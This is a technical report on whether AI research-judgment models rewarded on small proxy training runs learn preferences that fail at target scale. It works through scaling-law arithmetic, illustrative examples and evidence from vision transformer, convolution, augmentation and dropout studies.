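# Does research judgment trained on small experiments learn to favor ideas that fail at scale?

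## Research judgment and why it is trained on small runs

Research judgment, often called research taste, is the ability to tell before running an experiment which idea is likely to work. In machine learning, an "idea" usually means a change to how a model is built or trained, such as a different network layout or a new rule for updating the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ideas take little effort to think up, but testing one means training a model, which takes a lot of computing. A laboratory therefore always has more ideas than it can try, and researchers have to choose which ones to test.

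AI systems have improved faster at running experiments than at choosing them. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, all of whom expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. The gap remained two years later. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used more than 90,000 proposals to compare six language models with human research communities in four fields. The models reached about 26 percent of the human level at matching the literature a community cites, and 18 percent at matching its ideas. They could pick up a community's topics but rarely proposed the specific approaches it went on to pursue. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, a paper from Amazon and four universities, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that deciding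 what to try remains a bottleneck for AI research agents.

### Two ways to teach it

A developer can teach a language model research judgment by having it imitate people, or by letting it learn from the results of experiments.

Imitation requires a record of human judgments. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations as that record. It drew 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching papers from the same field and period where one had significantly more citations than the other. A language model read both titles and abstracts and guessed which paper had more citations. It was trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), receiving a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. This training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 percent on a test set of 1,000 pairs. However, the model learned to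 predict what other researchers take up, and a method can collect many citations from people who never run it on a large model.

Expert opinion is a more direct source, but experts disagree. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals. At first, one researcher's preferences matched another's only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after the researchers held discussions in pairs and Baig and colleagues dropped every judgment not held with strong confidence. Further filtering left a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals, on which experts score an estimated 77 percent and the best AI model scored 60 percent. AI safety proposals are a hard case because most can't be checked against a numerical result. Still, labels this scarce and uncertain are poor training data.

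Many machine-learning ideas can be tested by training one model with the change and one without it, then measuring which is better. A judge can then learn from pairs of ideas and results instead of opinions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gathered 2,653 such records and gave portions of them to language models to read. The models then acted as research world models, which predict the result of an experiment without running it. The result can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. A language model proposes a change, a computer runs the experiment, and the measured result makes the model more or less likely to propose similar changes. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, trained on this kind of feedback. Measured results are harder to dispute than opinions, but each one comes from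 a run of a particular size.

### What a small run measures

A proxy run is a small, cheap training run that stands in for a larger one that matters. In the nanoGPT speedrun, for example, the task is to train a tiny language model on web text to a fixed score as fast as possible, using eight GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic of training). *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses the speedrun to train AI agents, with a reward that depends on how quickly the agent's code reaches the score. People are interested in whether the same techniques would help at the target scale, meaning the model size, data and compute at which they intend to use them, rather than in the tiny model itself.

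The score in the speedrun is a validation loss of 3.28. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data, so lower is better. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 27.

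Models split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token are hard to compare. Bits per byte instead divides the total loss, measured in base-2 logarithms, by the number of bytes in the text (a letter in plain English takes one byte). A model that gives all 256 possible byte values equal probability scores 8 bits per byte. A model that scores 1 bit per byte gives the correct next byte a probability of 1/2 on average (the geometric mean).

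The baseline is the standard recipe without the new idea, and the proxy gain is the baseline's loss minus the loss with the idea added. Lin and colleagues give a baseline of 0.9959 bits per byte for a model of 486 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens. An idea that lowered this to 0.9859 would have a proxy gain of 0.010. They ran each baseline three times, and for this model the results had a standard deviation of only 0.0008, so a gain of 0.010 would be much larger than the random variation. For one of their models with 153 million parameters, the standard deviation was 0.0056, and the same gain could easily be luck. More runs of the same size would show whether the gain is real, because random variation averages out, but they would not show whether it survives in a model a thousand times larger.

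For that question researchers turn to scaling laws, fitted formulas for how loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, uses a common form:

L(f) = a·f^b + c

Here f is the compute spent on training, L is the loss, c is the floor on the loss, and b is a negative number that sets how fast the loss approaches that floor as compute grows. If b were −0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the loss that remains above the floor. A developer trains several models of increasing size, fits a, b and c to the results, and uses the fitted curve to forecast the loss of a model too expensive to train more than once. Each recipe has its own curve, and the formula allows two curves to cross.

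An inductive bias is an assumption that designers build into a model instead of leaving the model to learn it from data. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognising images, are the usual example. They examine an image through small windows and apply the same filter at every position, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object is the same wherever it appears. Xiao counts inductive biases among the tools of an older kind of machine learning, in which data were scarce and the main danger was that a model would memorise its examples. In his account, language-model training instead has more text than the available compute can fit. Assumptions that make up for missing data are less useful there.

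### The price of a reward

Reinforcement learning needs many rewards, and the arithmetic in Lin and colleagues' paper shows why those rewards come from small runs. Training their 486-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on one B200, a recent Nvidia GPU. A modest training programme for a judge might have 100 updates, each using 32 research situations with 8 proposals per situation, for a total of 25,600 proposals. Running all of them at this scale would take about 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

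A model with 486 million parameters is small. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, an estimate Xiao also uses. By that estimate, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs about 25,000 times as much compute. At the same efficiency, one run would take around 1.1 million GPU-hours, nearly as much as all 25,600 small runs together. Scoring 25,600 proposals at the larger size would cost around $400 billion.

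To save compute, researchers train research judgment on small runs. In the experiments that *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes, each proposed change to the pretraining of a language model ran on 8 GPUs, and a single batch of proposals still occupied 1,024 GPUs at once. The reward was the reciprocal of the validation loss, or zero if the code failed. Wang and colleagues' records average about 65 hours each on an H100, an older Nvidia chip, and the pretraining records come from models of roughly 100 to 190 million parameters. Lin and colleagues replaced most runs with forecasts from a research world model, which drew on only 200 real runs. This saves a lot of compute, but those 200 runs were small too, so the forecasting model's only evidence about large models is whatever it picked up from published papers.

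### The claim and its history

This report examines the claim that training on small runs distorts what a judge learns. Some ideas, especially those with a lot of hand-built structure, are said to bring a clear gain in a proxy run but a smaller gain, or a loss, at target scale. If so, a judge rewarded for proxy gains will come to favour these ideas. More proxy runs will only reinforce the preference, because the error comes from a systematic difference between small and large models (scale bias), not from random variation. Such a judge could score very well on every test at the size it trained on and still send a laboratory's most expensive runs to the wrong ideas.

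Versions of this worry are older than AI judges. The best known is in Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which describes a pattern that recurs across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system. This helps in the short term, but progress later plateaus and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. The breakthrough then comes from a general method that uses more computation. In chess, a program using massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

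Sutton's explanation applies to trained judges more directly than his examples do. He writes that most researchers work as if the available computation were constant, in which case using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. Over a period slightly longer than a typical project, computation grows and that advantage disappears. In a proxy run with a fixed budget, compute really is constant, so anything that substitutes for it is rewarded. Sutton also blames the personal satisfaction researchers get from building in what they know. An AI judge may lack that motive, but the constant budget still applies.

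The essay is limited as evidence because it compares whole research traditions over decades and contains no case in which somebody measured one idea at several sizes. Sutton also chose the examples himself. His computer vision example is less clear-cut than it looks, because the modern networks he contrasts with the older, hand-designed methods still used convolution, which is itself an inductive bias.

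Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, applies the worry to individual training recipes. He uses "scaling law crossover" for cases where one method beats another below some size and loses to it above, and he reports three from his own training of language models. He warns that such crossovers can lead to "biased search spaces", where researchers who put too much weight on small-scale results may miss approaches that excel only at large scale. His example is the vision transformer, an image model with much less built-in structure than a convolutional network. He adds that a poor idea can be promoted because the baseline was weak, and a good one dropped because nobody tuned its settings for the larger size. His three cases concern learning rates, weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and a package of changes that includes rescaling the training signal, and none involves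 human knowledge of a subject. If they are typical, scale bias is real but does not closely follow the distinction between hand-built and learned methods.

Sholto Douglas, then working on Google's Gemini models, described the problem as routine in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think* (2024). He said his colleagues test an idea at several sizes and then have to guess whether the trend will hold. "Things which can help at smaller scales can actually hurt at larger scales," he said. He gave this as a reason to keep training big models, since a team that does all its research at small scale, and keeps getting more efficient there, may have "gone off the path to actually eventually scale". Douglas gave no examples, and he mentioned that most of his own work had been on making models run faster, with some on pretraining. He also said that compute and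 taste held the Gemini team back more than engineering labour did.

People have since cited his remarks in online forum debates about how much AI could speed up AI research. One commenter who quoted them argued that researchers have published many ideas that looked promising on small budgets but brought no gain, or did harm, at larger ones. The commenter guessed that developers therefore test a new algorithm with at least a hundredth of the final compute before relying on it, but admitted to having no first-hand evidence or concrete numbers. Another forum writer argued that tricks often fail to carry over from small scale to large or from large to small, and concluded that ten times as many small experiments would produce far less than ten times the progress.

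The best reply in these exchanges is that a strong version of the argument would rule out progress that has in fact carried over to larger models. If findings at one scale had no bearing on models with ten or a hundred times the compute, all algorithmic progress so far would be irrelevant to future models of that size, and earlier progress would be irrelevant to today's models. Yet developers still use the transformer (the network design behind current language models), batch normalisation (which keeps signals inside a network in a steady range) and mixture-of-experts layers (which activate only part of the network for each token). The commenter who had quoted Douglas partly agreed, saying that old progress still counts but that adding to it takes ever larger experiments.

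That exchange rules out the view that small runs teach nothing about large ones, but it neither proves nor refutes the narrower claim about particular kinds of idea. Developers kept the transformer and the ideas that accompanied it after trying them at one size after another, so the survival of those ideas is weak evidence about the ones developers dropped.

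## How a small-run reward can teach the wrong preference

The claim that small runs can distort a judge's preferences rests on four premises:

1. An idea's gain depends on the scale at which a developer uses it.
2. Gains change with scale differently for different kinds of idea.
3. A learner fits its reward, and here the reward is the proxy gain.
4. Results from a single scale do not show how a gain changes with scale.

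Even if all four are true, the size of the effect depends on how fast gains change with scale and on whether the ideas with the largest proxy gains also lose the most at scale.

There is little doubt that gains depend on scale, since researchers have found that the ranking of ideas changes with model size in both image and language models. There is less evidence about which kinds of idea scale well or poorly. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained a range of language-model designs at several sizes and fitted a line to each design's performance against compute. The slope was 0.54 for the standard transformer and only 0.08 for ALBERT, a design that reuses one set of parameters in every layer. They concluded that designs close to the transformer tended to scale like it, while changing the inductive bias altered scaling significantly.

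Rewards based on results at a single model size are already used in practice. Lin and colleagues measure each gain on a task with a fixed model family, model size and training budget. The reward for the model they train is based on that gain and doesn't include results at any other size.

### Why one scale cannot reveal the slope

A simple model makes the argument exact. Call each tenfold increase in compute a decade, and let D be the number of decades between the proxy run and the target scale. An idea's gain at that distance is

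G(D) = a + bD

Here a is the true proxy gain and b is the slope with scale, the amount by which the gain changes per decade. (These letters have nothing to do with the a and b of the scaling-law formula.) The proxy run gives the reward

r = a + noise

where the noise averages zero over many runs. The slope b does not appear in the reward at all.

Even after seeing a million proxy runs, a judge cannot tell whether every slope is zero, so that proxy gains carry over unchanged, or every idea loses half its proxy gain with each tenfold increase in scale. In the second case, all gains would vanish after a hundredfold increase, and beyond that the ranking would be exactly backwards. Both possibilities produce the same rewards with the same probabilities, so no learning method can distinguish them from these data. Any assumption the judge makes about slopes has to come from elsewhere, such as the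 research papers in its pretraining data. A judge that ignores scale in effect assumes that all ideas have the same slope.

The straight line is a simplification that is reasonable only over a few orders of magnitude. Under the scaling-law formula, a gain is the difference between two curves that each level off at a floor, so it can't rise or fall forever.

### Noise and scale bias

In an example with invented numbers, idea A beats the baseline by 3 points in a proxy run, but its lead shrinks by 0.5 points with each tenfold increase in compute. Idea B starts 1 point below the baseline and gains 1 point with each tenfold increase. The two ideas are equal after D tenfold increases, where 3 − 0.5D = −1 + D. This gives D ≈ 2.7, or about 460 times the proxy compute. At 10,000 times the proxy compute, A beats the baseline by 1 point and B beats it by 3.

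Now suppose each measured gain has a standard deviation of 2 points. If a point is a thousandth of a bit per byte, this is between the smallest and largest run-to-run variation in Lin and colleagues' baselines. The difference between one run of A and one run of B averages 4 points, with a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8. B looks better only when the difference falls more than 1.4 standard deviations below its average, so a judge that sees one run of each will prefer A about 92 percent of the time. With four runs of each, it will prefer A 99.8 percent of the time, and with 100 runs, practically always.

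This is the right answer for a small model but the wrong one for a model 10,000 times larger, and each extra proxy run makes the judge more confident in it. The 8 percent of single runs that favoured B gave the wrong answer for the small model, which happened to be the right answer for the large one.

Noise is a separate problem. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark that compares the research judgment of AI systems with that of human experts, repeated 24 experiments nine times each with fresh random seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices). From the variation, it estimated that even the best possible forecasts of the results would have an average error of at least 0.211 on the benchmark's scaled measure. Averaging over repeated runs would reduce this kind of error.

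König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, borrow terms from the social sciences to distinguish noise from scale bias. Statistical validity is whether an estimate is reliable given a limited and noisy sample, and researchers can secure it by training enough small models. External validity is whether an effect found in one setting holds in the setting that matters. König and colleagues write that experiments on small models alone cannot establish external validity, so researchers have to check with larger ones.

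Small runs can also mislead systematically for reasons other than size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 training datasets by the loss of a 125-million-parameter model, using the same settings for every dataset. They compared this ranking with one from a one-billion-parameter model, whose settings they tuned separately for each dataset. When the small model used a standard learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters), the two rankings disagreed badly. With model size held fixed, a slightly higher learning rate reversed the order of two versions of one dataset.

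Their explanation is that when an update is very small, how much it lowers the validation loss depends mainly on how well the training data steer the model in the right direction. A second effect, which depends on the curvature of the loss, grows with the square of the learning rate and can outweigh the first when updates are larger. When they retrained the small model with a learning rate at least 30 times lower, the rank correlation with the large model rose above 0.95 (1 would be perfect agreement). The error was therefore systematic, and a better-designed proxy run removed most of it. However, the larger model had only eight times as many parameters and the ideas were all datasets, so the fix may not work for much larger models or for changes to a model's design.

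### Which effects of scale matter

If every idea gains 2 points less at the target scale than on the proxy, a judge's ranking of the ideas stays the same. Lin and colleagues' training method would also remove this offset, because it subtracts the average reward of eight proposals for the same task from the reward of each. The offset still matters when a developer decides whether to change the baseline at all, since it could turn every gain into a loss.

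Gains can also shrink with scale without changing sign, which is normal under scaling laws. Suppose an idea always removes the same percentage of the loss above the irreducible floor. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts that loss by about a fifth, it also cuts the gain by about a fifth, so a gain of 0.010 bits per byte would shrink to about 0.004 after four such increases. If all gains shrank at the same rate, a judge trained on small runs would overestimate the value of every idea at scale but still rank the ideas correctly.

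A change of sign is more serious. Idea A's gain falls to zero at six decades and becomes a loss beyond that. Idea B changes from harmful to useful after one decade. Someone who followed the proxy results would add A to a model that it damages and would never try B again.

Two ideas can change order while both still beat the baseline. Between 2.7 and 6 decades, A and B both do, but B gives the larger gain. A laboratory that chose A would see an improvement in its large run and have no obvious reason to suspect a mistake, so reversals are hard to notice when a laboratory can afford only one run at full size.

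### When preferences become opposite

I picked A and B because their curves cross, but a judge learns from thousands of ideas. Its overall preferences are distorted only if ideas with large gains in small runs tend to scale poorly.

 Let a vary across ideas with a standard deviation of σa, let b vary with a standard deviation of σb, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The covariance between an idea's proxy gain and its gain at D decades is then

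Cov(a, a + bD) = σa² + Dρσaσb

The term σa² is always positive, because a good start carries over to larger models. If ρ is zero or positive, proxy gains remain a useful guide at any distance. If ρ is negative, the other term pulls the covariance down as D grows, and the total falls below zero only when

D > σa / (−ρσb)

In another invented example, σa = 2, σb = 1 and ρ = −0.5, so the threshold is 2/0.5, or 4 decades. The table shows the correlation between proxy gain and target gain at several distances. It also shows the share of random pairs of ideas that a judge with perfect knowledge of proxy gains would rank correctly for the target scale, assuming a and b are jointly normal.

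| Decades above proxy scale | Compute compared with proxy run | Correlation of proxy and target gain | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 10× | 0.87 | 83% |
| 2 | 100× | 0.50 | 67% |
| 3 | 1,000× | 0.19 | 56% |
| 4 | 10,000× | 0.00 | 50% |
| 6 | 1,000,000× | −0.19 | 44% |

When the target is three decades away, the judge's preferences are weak but still point the right way. Each extra point of proxy gain predicts about a quarter of a point at target scale. A developer would do better, on average, by reversing the judge's advice only if the target were more than four decades away. So a negative link between proxy gain and slope makes the judge's preferences opposite to the right ones only when the target is also far enough away.

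Going from Lin and colleagues' 486-million-parameter run to a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 25,000 times the compute, or 4.4 decades. That is slightly past the threshold in this example, but the threshold depends heavily on the invented values. With ρ = −0.25 it would be eight decades, and with σb = 2 it would be only two. Estimating ρ from real experiments takes care because a lucky proxy run raises the measured proxy gain and lowers the measured slope, so noise alone can make ρ look negative.

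Noise in the reward multiplies every correlation in the table by σa/√(σa² + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the noise. With s = 2 and one run per idea, the factor is 0.71. Because the factor is always positive, noise can weaken a judge's preferences but can't reverse them. Repeating each proxy run brings the factor closer to 1, which makes the judge better at choosing for the target scale below the threshold and more reliably wrong above it. Even below the threshold, repetition reinforces mistakes about particular pairs such as A and B.

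### Why searching harder exposes the error

Laboratories use a judge to find the best idea out of many, not to rank random pairs, and this selects extreme cases. In the example above, the best of 100 ideas by proxy gain is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, or 5 points if the average is zero. Because of the negative correlation, its expected slope is about −1.25 points per decade, so at three decades its expected gain is only 1.25 points. Searching 1,000 ideas instead would raise the expected proxy gain by 1.5 points but the expected target gain by less than 0.4.

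Past the threshold, searching through more ideas makes the selected idea worse. At six decades, the best of 100 ideas is on average 2.5 points worse than the baseline, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 points worse. An idea picked at random would be no worse than the baseline on average.

Reinforcement learning changes which ideas the model proposes, rather than only picking from a fixed list. Lin and colleagues found that this can make a judge less accurate. They gave a research world model 100 real experimental records, used it to forecast gains, and trained a second model to propose ideas with high forecasts. Early in training, the world model ranked pairs of new proposals correctly 72 percent of the time. After 128 training steps, with the same records, it was right only 37 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

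For example, the world model predicted a gain of between 0.7 and 1.25 from one change to the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters), but the measured result was −1.46. The change's share of the training proposals for NanoChat, the model family concerned, rose from 30 percent to 79 percent by step 64. In a parallel version of the experiment, the researchers periodically ran some of the highest-rated proposals and added the measured results to the records. In that version, the change's share fell to 8 percent, and the world model still ranked 61 percent of pairs correctly at the end. Running randomly chosen proposals instead was less effective, which suggests that the damaging errors were among the proposals the judge rated highest.

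This was a forecasting error at a fixed scale, and not scale bias. The two can add up:

target gain = forecast + (proxy gain − forecast) + (target gain − proxy gain)

Researchers can use fresh proxy runs to measure and correct the first gap, between forecast and proxy gain, but not the second, between proxy gain and gain at the target scale. A proposer that has learned to find ideas with large, real proxy gains could still be moving towards ideas that fail at the target scale, while the training records show steady progress.

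### Could a judge learn the slopes?

The strongest reply to the argument is that developers can train a judge across scales by telling it the target model's size and showing it the same ideas tested at several sizes. The judge could then learn, for example, that a certain kind of built-in assumption loses value as models grow, and apply this to a new idea that nobody has tried on a large model. Lin and colleagues already include the model size and training budget in each task description.

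Some evidence suggests that judges can reuse what they learn. In experiments with research world models, Wang and colleagues found that real records improved the ranking of untested ideas in the same research setting, raising the rank correlation by 0.27. Using records to choose which experiments to run also raised the best gain achieved, by 15.8 percent with records from the same setting and 11.6 percent with records from other settings. But transferring knowledge between research settings is a different skill from predicting how an idea's gain changes with model size.

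Forecasts of large runs from small ones can also be accurate. König and colleagues cite a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose developers predicted its performance from models trained with 1,000 times less compute. *Skaling* (2026) fits a new scaling law to low-compute runs and forecasts 112 high-compute runs with an average error of 0.6 percent. Both examples forecast the loss of a known recipe, and choosing between ideas requires more precision. At a baseline loss of about 1 bit per byte, a 0.6 percent error is 0.006 bits per byte, more than half of a gain of 0.010 bits per byte. Some of the error may cancel when a developer compares two similar recipes, but these forecasts don't show how much.

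In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) make the best case for learning from small models. The scaling laws they fitted to language models of 4 to 34 million parameters held for models of up to 268 million, but only after extensive tuning of settings such as the learning rate. They found no usable law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per scale and an imprecise one with 64, and they needed 256 for an accurate one.

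Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A reward from one untuned run therefore partly measures how well the settings happened to suit the idea. It may also favour ideas that make small models easier to tune, an advantage that would fade as models grow.

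The sizes also have to be far apart. Suppose a developer tests an idea once at proxy scale and once at 10 times that scale, with noise of 2 points each time, then extends the line through the two results on a log axis to 1,000 times proxy scale. The forecast has a standard error of 7.2 points, far larger than the gains in the illustration. Moving the larger run to 100 times proxy scale cuts the error to 3.2 points, but that run needs 100 times as much compute as the proxy run. Lourie and colleagues likewise recommend a few widely separated sizes over many close together.

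Even careful fits become unreliable far from the data. Lourie and colleagues' laws extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude in model size, but beyond that, small sampling errors grew until the forecasts depended mostly on the estimated floor of the loss. The researchers then compared placing normalisation layers before or after each main operation in a transformer. Placing them before was better at the sizes tested, but which design looked better for a very large model depended on the choice of formula. The fitted curves implied that placing them after would eventually win if each design had its own floor, while placing them before stayed ahead if the floor was shared.

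Xiao had a similar problem with the package of changes that includes rescaling the training signal. He fitted curves to five model sizes and forecast that the package would fall behind the baseline at 4,000 to 5,000 exaflops of training compute (an exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations). It fell behind at 200 to 300. He was right that the package would eventually do worse, but he overestimated the compute at which this would happen by more than ten times. A laboratory that trusted his forecast would have chosen the worse recipe for any model trained with an amount of compute between the actual and predicted crossings.

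The remaining difficulty is compute. Lourie and colleagues' comparison of the two designs took more than 1,500 runs and about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs, and a judge would need such measurements for many ideas. It would take less compute to measure a limited number of ideas at several sizes and let the judge learn a typical slope for each kind. That only works if ideas of the same recognisable kind have similar slopes, which the original argument also assumes. In that case, single-scale training can produce a consistent bias, but a judge could learn to correct it. Otherwise, there is less reason to expect a consistent bias, and a judge could learn little about an idea's slope without testing that idea at more than one size.

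## Image models: convolution against the vision transformer

Researchers have compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which drop most of convolution's built-in assumptions, on training sets of tens of thousands to about four billion images. If hand-built assumptions help small models but not large ones, these comparisons should show it.

### What convolution builds in

Small windows and shared filters greatly reduce the number of weights. A convolutional filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, while an unrestricted layer would need 150,528 to connect a single output to every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. But with small filters, distant parts of an image can affect each other only after many layers. Applying the same filter at every position is also the simplest case of the built-in symmetries that some molecular models use.

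*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which drops most of this. It cuts an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and a standard transformer processes them like the words of a sentence. In every layer, an operation called attention can combine information from any two patches, however far apart. Each position in the sequence has its own learned code, but at the start of training the codes carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so the model has to learn that from the images.

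The vision transformer learned much of the two-dimensional layout of images from training. Nearby patches ended up with similar position codes, and the codes reflected the rows and columns of the image. In the early layers, some parts of the attention mechanism combined only nearby patches, as a convolutional filter does. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried supplying the two-dimensional layout by hand, but this did not improve accuracy. In a quick test, that version scored 64.0 percent, compared with 64.2 percent for the ordinary learned codes and 61.4 percent for a model with no position information.

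### Where the order changed

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared their transformers with ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks, after training on three datasets. ImageNet has 1.3 million labelled images, ImageNet-21k has 14 million, and JFT-300M, a private Google collection, has 303 million. They then fine-tuned the models, which means briefly training them further on a new task, and measured how often each labelled ImageNet test images correctly.

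When trained only on ImageNet, the transformers finished a few percentage points behind ResNets of comparable size. On the larger datasets, the transformers overtook the ResNets. After training on JFT-300M, the largest transformer reached 88.55 percent accuracy and the best ResNet 87.54. The transformer led by only one point, but it took 2,500 core-days to train on Google's TPU chips, while the ResNet took 9,900.

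The best transformer size also changed with the training set. When trained on ImageNet, a transformer with 86 million parameters beat one with 307 million by 1.4 points. When trained on JFT-300M, the larger one led by 3.0 points.

To find out where the order reversed, the team trained models on random subsets of JFT-300M with 9, 30 and 90 million images. They used the same settings for each and added no regularization (techniques that stop a model from memorizing its examples). A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed on 9 million images but better on 90 million or more. The same was true of a larger transformer and ResNet.

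The team also varied the compute while training every model on the full JFT-300M dataset. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for the models that match most closely in compute. The hybrids are transformers that receive the output of a small ResNet instead of raw patches.

| Training compute (exaflops) | ResNet | Vision transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 55 | 77.5% | 80.7% | – |
| 196 to 246 | 82.1% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
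| 563 to 859 | 85.0% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| 1,126 to 1,668 | 85.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| 3,306 to 4,262 | 87.2% | 88.1% | – |

With plenty of data, the transformer beat the ResNet even at the lowest compute. The ResNets had noticeably less compute in the last three rows, which exaggerates the transformer's lead there, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues estimated that ResNets needed two to four times as much compute to match the transformer. The reversal therefore came from the number of images, not the size of the model. Comparing small models would have shown which architecture was better if they were trained on a large dataset, but not if they were trained on a small one.

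The hybrids come closer to the pattern that the scale-bias argument predicts. Adding convolution to a transformer gave a gain of 1.3 points at around 200 exaflops, 0.3 at around 800 and none at around 1,600. The hybrids used slightly more compute than the plain transformers, so these figures slightly overstate the benefit. Data was abundant at every size, yet the benefit of building in convolution disappeared within a tenfold increase in compute. Convolution did not become harmful at any size tested.

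### Assumptions as a substitute for data

At small scale, convolution can outperform transformers by a wide margin. In *On the Bias Against Inductive Biases*, Cazenavette and Lucey (2021) used four GPUs to train networks of one, three and six blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. They trained the networks to fill in missing pixels, then tested how well the learned features worked for classifying the images. Convolutional networks did best on both tasks, followed by the MLP-mixer, which replaces attention with a fixed pattern of connections between positions. Transformers came a distant third and learned little about which colour values resemble each other, while the convolutional networks recovered most of that structure.

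Cazenavette and Lucey pointed out that image-GPT, a transformer with up to 6.8 billion parameters, succeeds without these assumptions. They suggested that small networks lack the capacity to learn such facts from scratch. They could not tell whether the data or the architecture was the limit, but thought it was probably both. Their settings may also have handicapped the transformers, because the learning rate peaked at 0.01 for every design, more than three times the highest rate Dosovitskiy and colleagues used for transformers.

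These results fit Xiao's view that built-in assumptions make up for missing data. He splits a model's test loss into two parts:

test loss = training loss + (test loss − training loss)

The part in brackets is the generalization gap, which is large when a model has memorised its examples. Restricting what a model can learn tends to raise the training loss, because the model can't fit its examples as freely. It also tends to shrink the gap, because the model has fewer wrong ways to fit them. When data is scarce, the gap is large, so the restriction helps. When a model trains on far more data than it can memorise, there is almost no gap to shrink, so only the increase in training loss remains.

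Xiao's measurements illustrate both cases. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, lowered training accuracy from about 85.6 to 80.7 percent but raised test accuracy from 70.3 to 76.4 percent. In a language model with 151 million parameters, the same kind of penalty changed the test loss from 2.980 to 2.975, which is no clear improvement. The two models differ in much more than their data, so the comparison does not isolate the mechanism.

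In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) ran a more controlled test. They trained vision transformers of several sizes under 28 combinations of regularization, such as randomly switching off parts of the network, and augmentation, which alters the training images at random or blends two of them. With well-chosen settings, models trained on ImageNet performed about as well as the same models trained without these techniques on ten times as many images.

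Augmentation and regularization became less useful when the models had more real data. On ImageNet, every kind helped. When the researchers switched to ImageNet-21k and kept compute constant, which cut training from 300 passes over the data to 30, almost every combination hurt all but the largest models. With ten times more compute, augmentation helped more of the models, but it still hurt the smaller ones.

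The effect of these techniques depends on how much a model can memorise, which rises with the number of parameters and training passes and falls with the number of images, so it does not simply fade with scale. A developer who tested augmentation on a small model with a large dataset would reject it, and might then miss a gain in a larger model. The usual warning about small runs concerns the opposite error, accepting an idea that fails at scale.

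Steiner and colleagues' results also show a reversal with model size. The next table compares 300 passes over ImageNet with 30 passes over ImageNet-21k, which take about the same compute, using the best settings found for each model. The scores are ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet-21k | Gain from the larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 million | 69.6% | 68.9% | −0.7 |
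| 22 million | 77.5% | 76.0% | −1.5 |
| 86 million | 78.7% | 80.4% | +1.7 |
| 307 million | 74.0% | 82.1% | +8.0 |

A judge that saw only the two smaller models would learn that the broader dataset isn't worth using. That lesson would come partly from the choice of test. Steiner and colleagues warn that ImageNet scores overstate the quality of models trained on ImageNet, and on a suite of 19 other tasks they found ImageNet-21k clearly better at equal compute.

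### Dropout when a model reads each text once

Dropout, which randomly removes some of a network's features at each training step, was for years a standard way to reduce memorisation. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from 2018 to 2020, all used it at a rate of 10 percent. Modern language models usually make only one pass over their training text, so they have little chance to memorise it.

In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether dropout still helps when a language model sees its training data only once. They trained a BERT model and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at several dropout rates. The models trained without dropout had lower loss and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering, but only marginally higher on a test of logical inference. Applying dropout only during the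 first 35 percent of training also made the results worse. In the largest model, a dropout rate of 15 percent hurt the results less than a rate of 30 percent.

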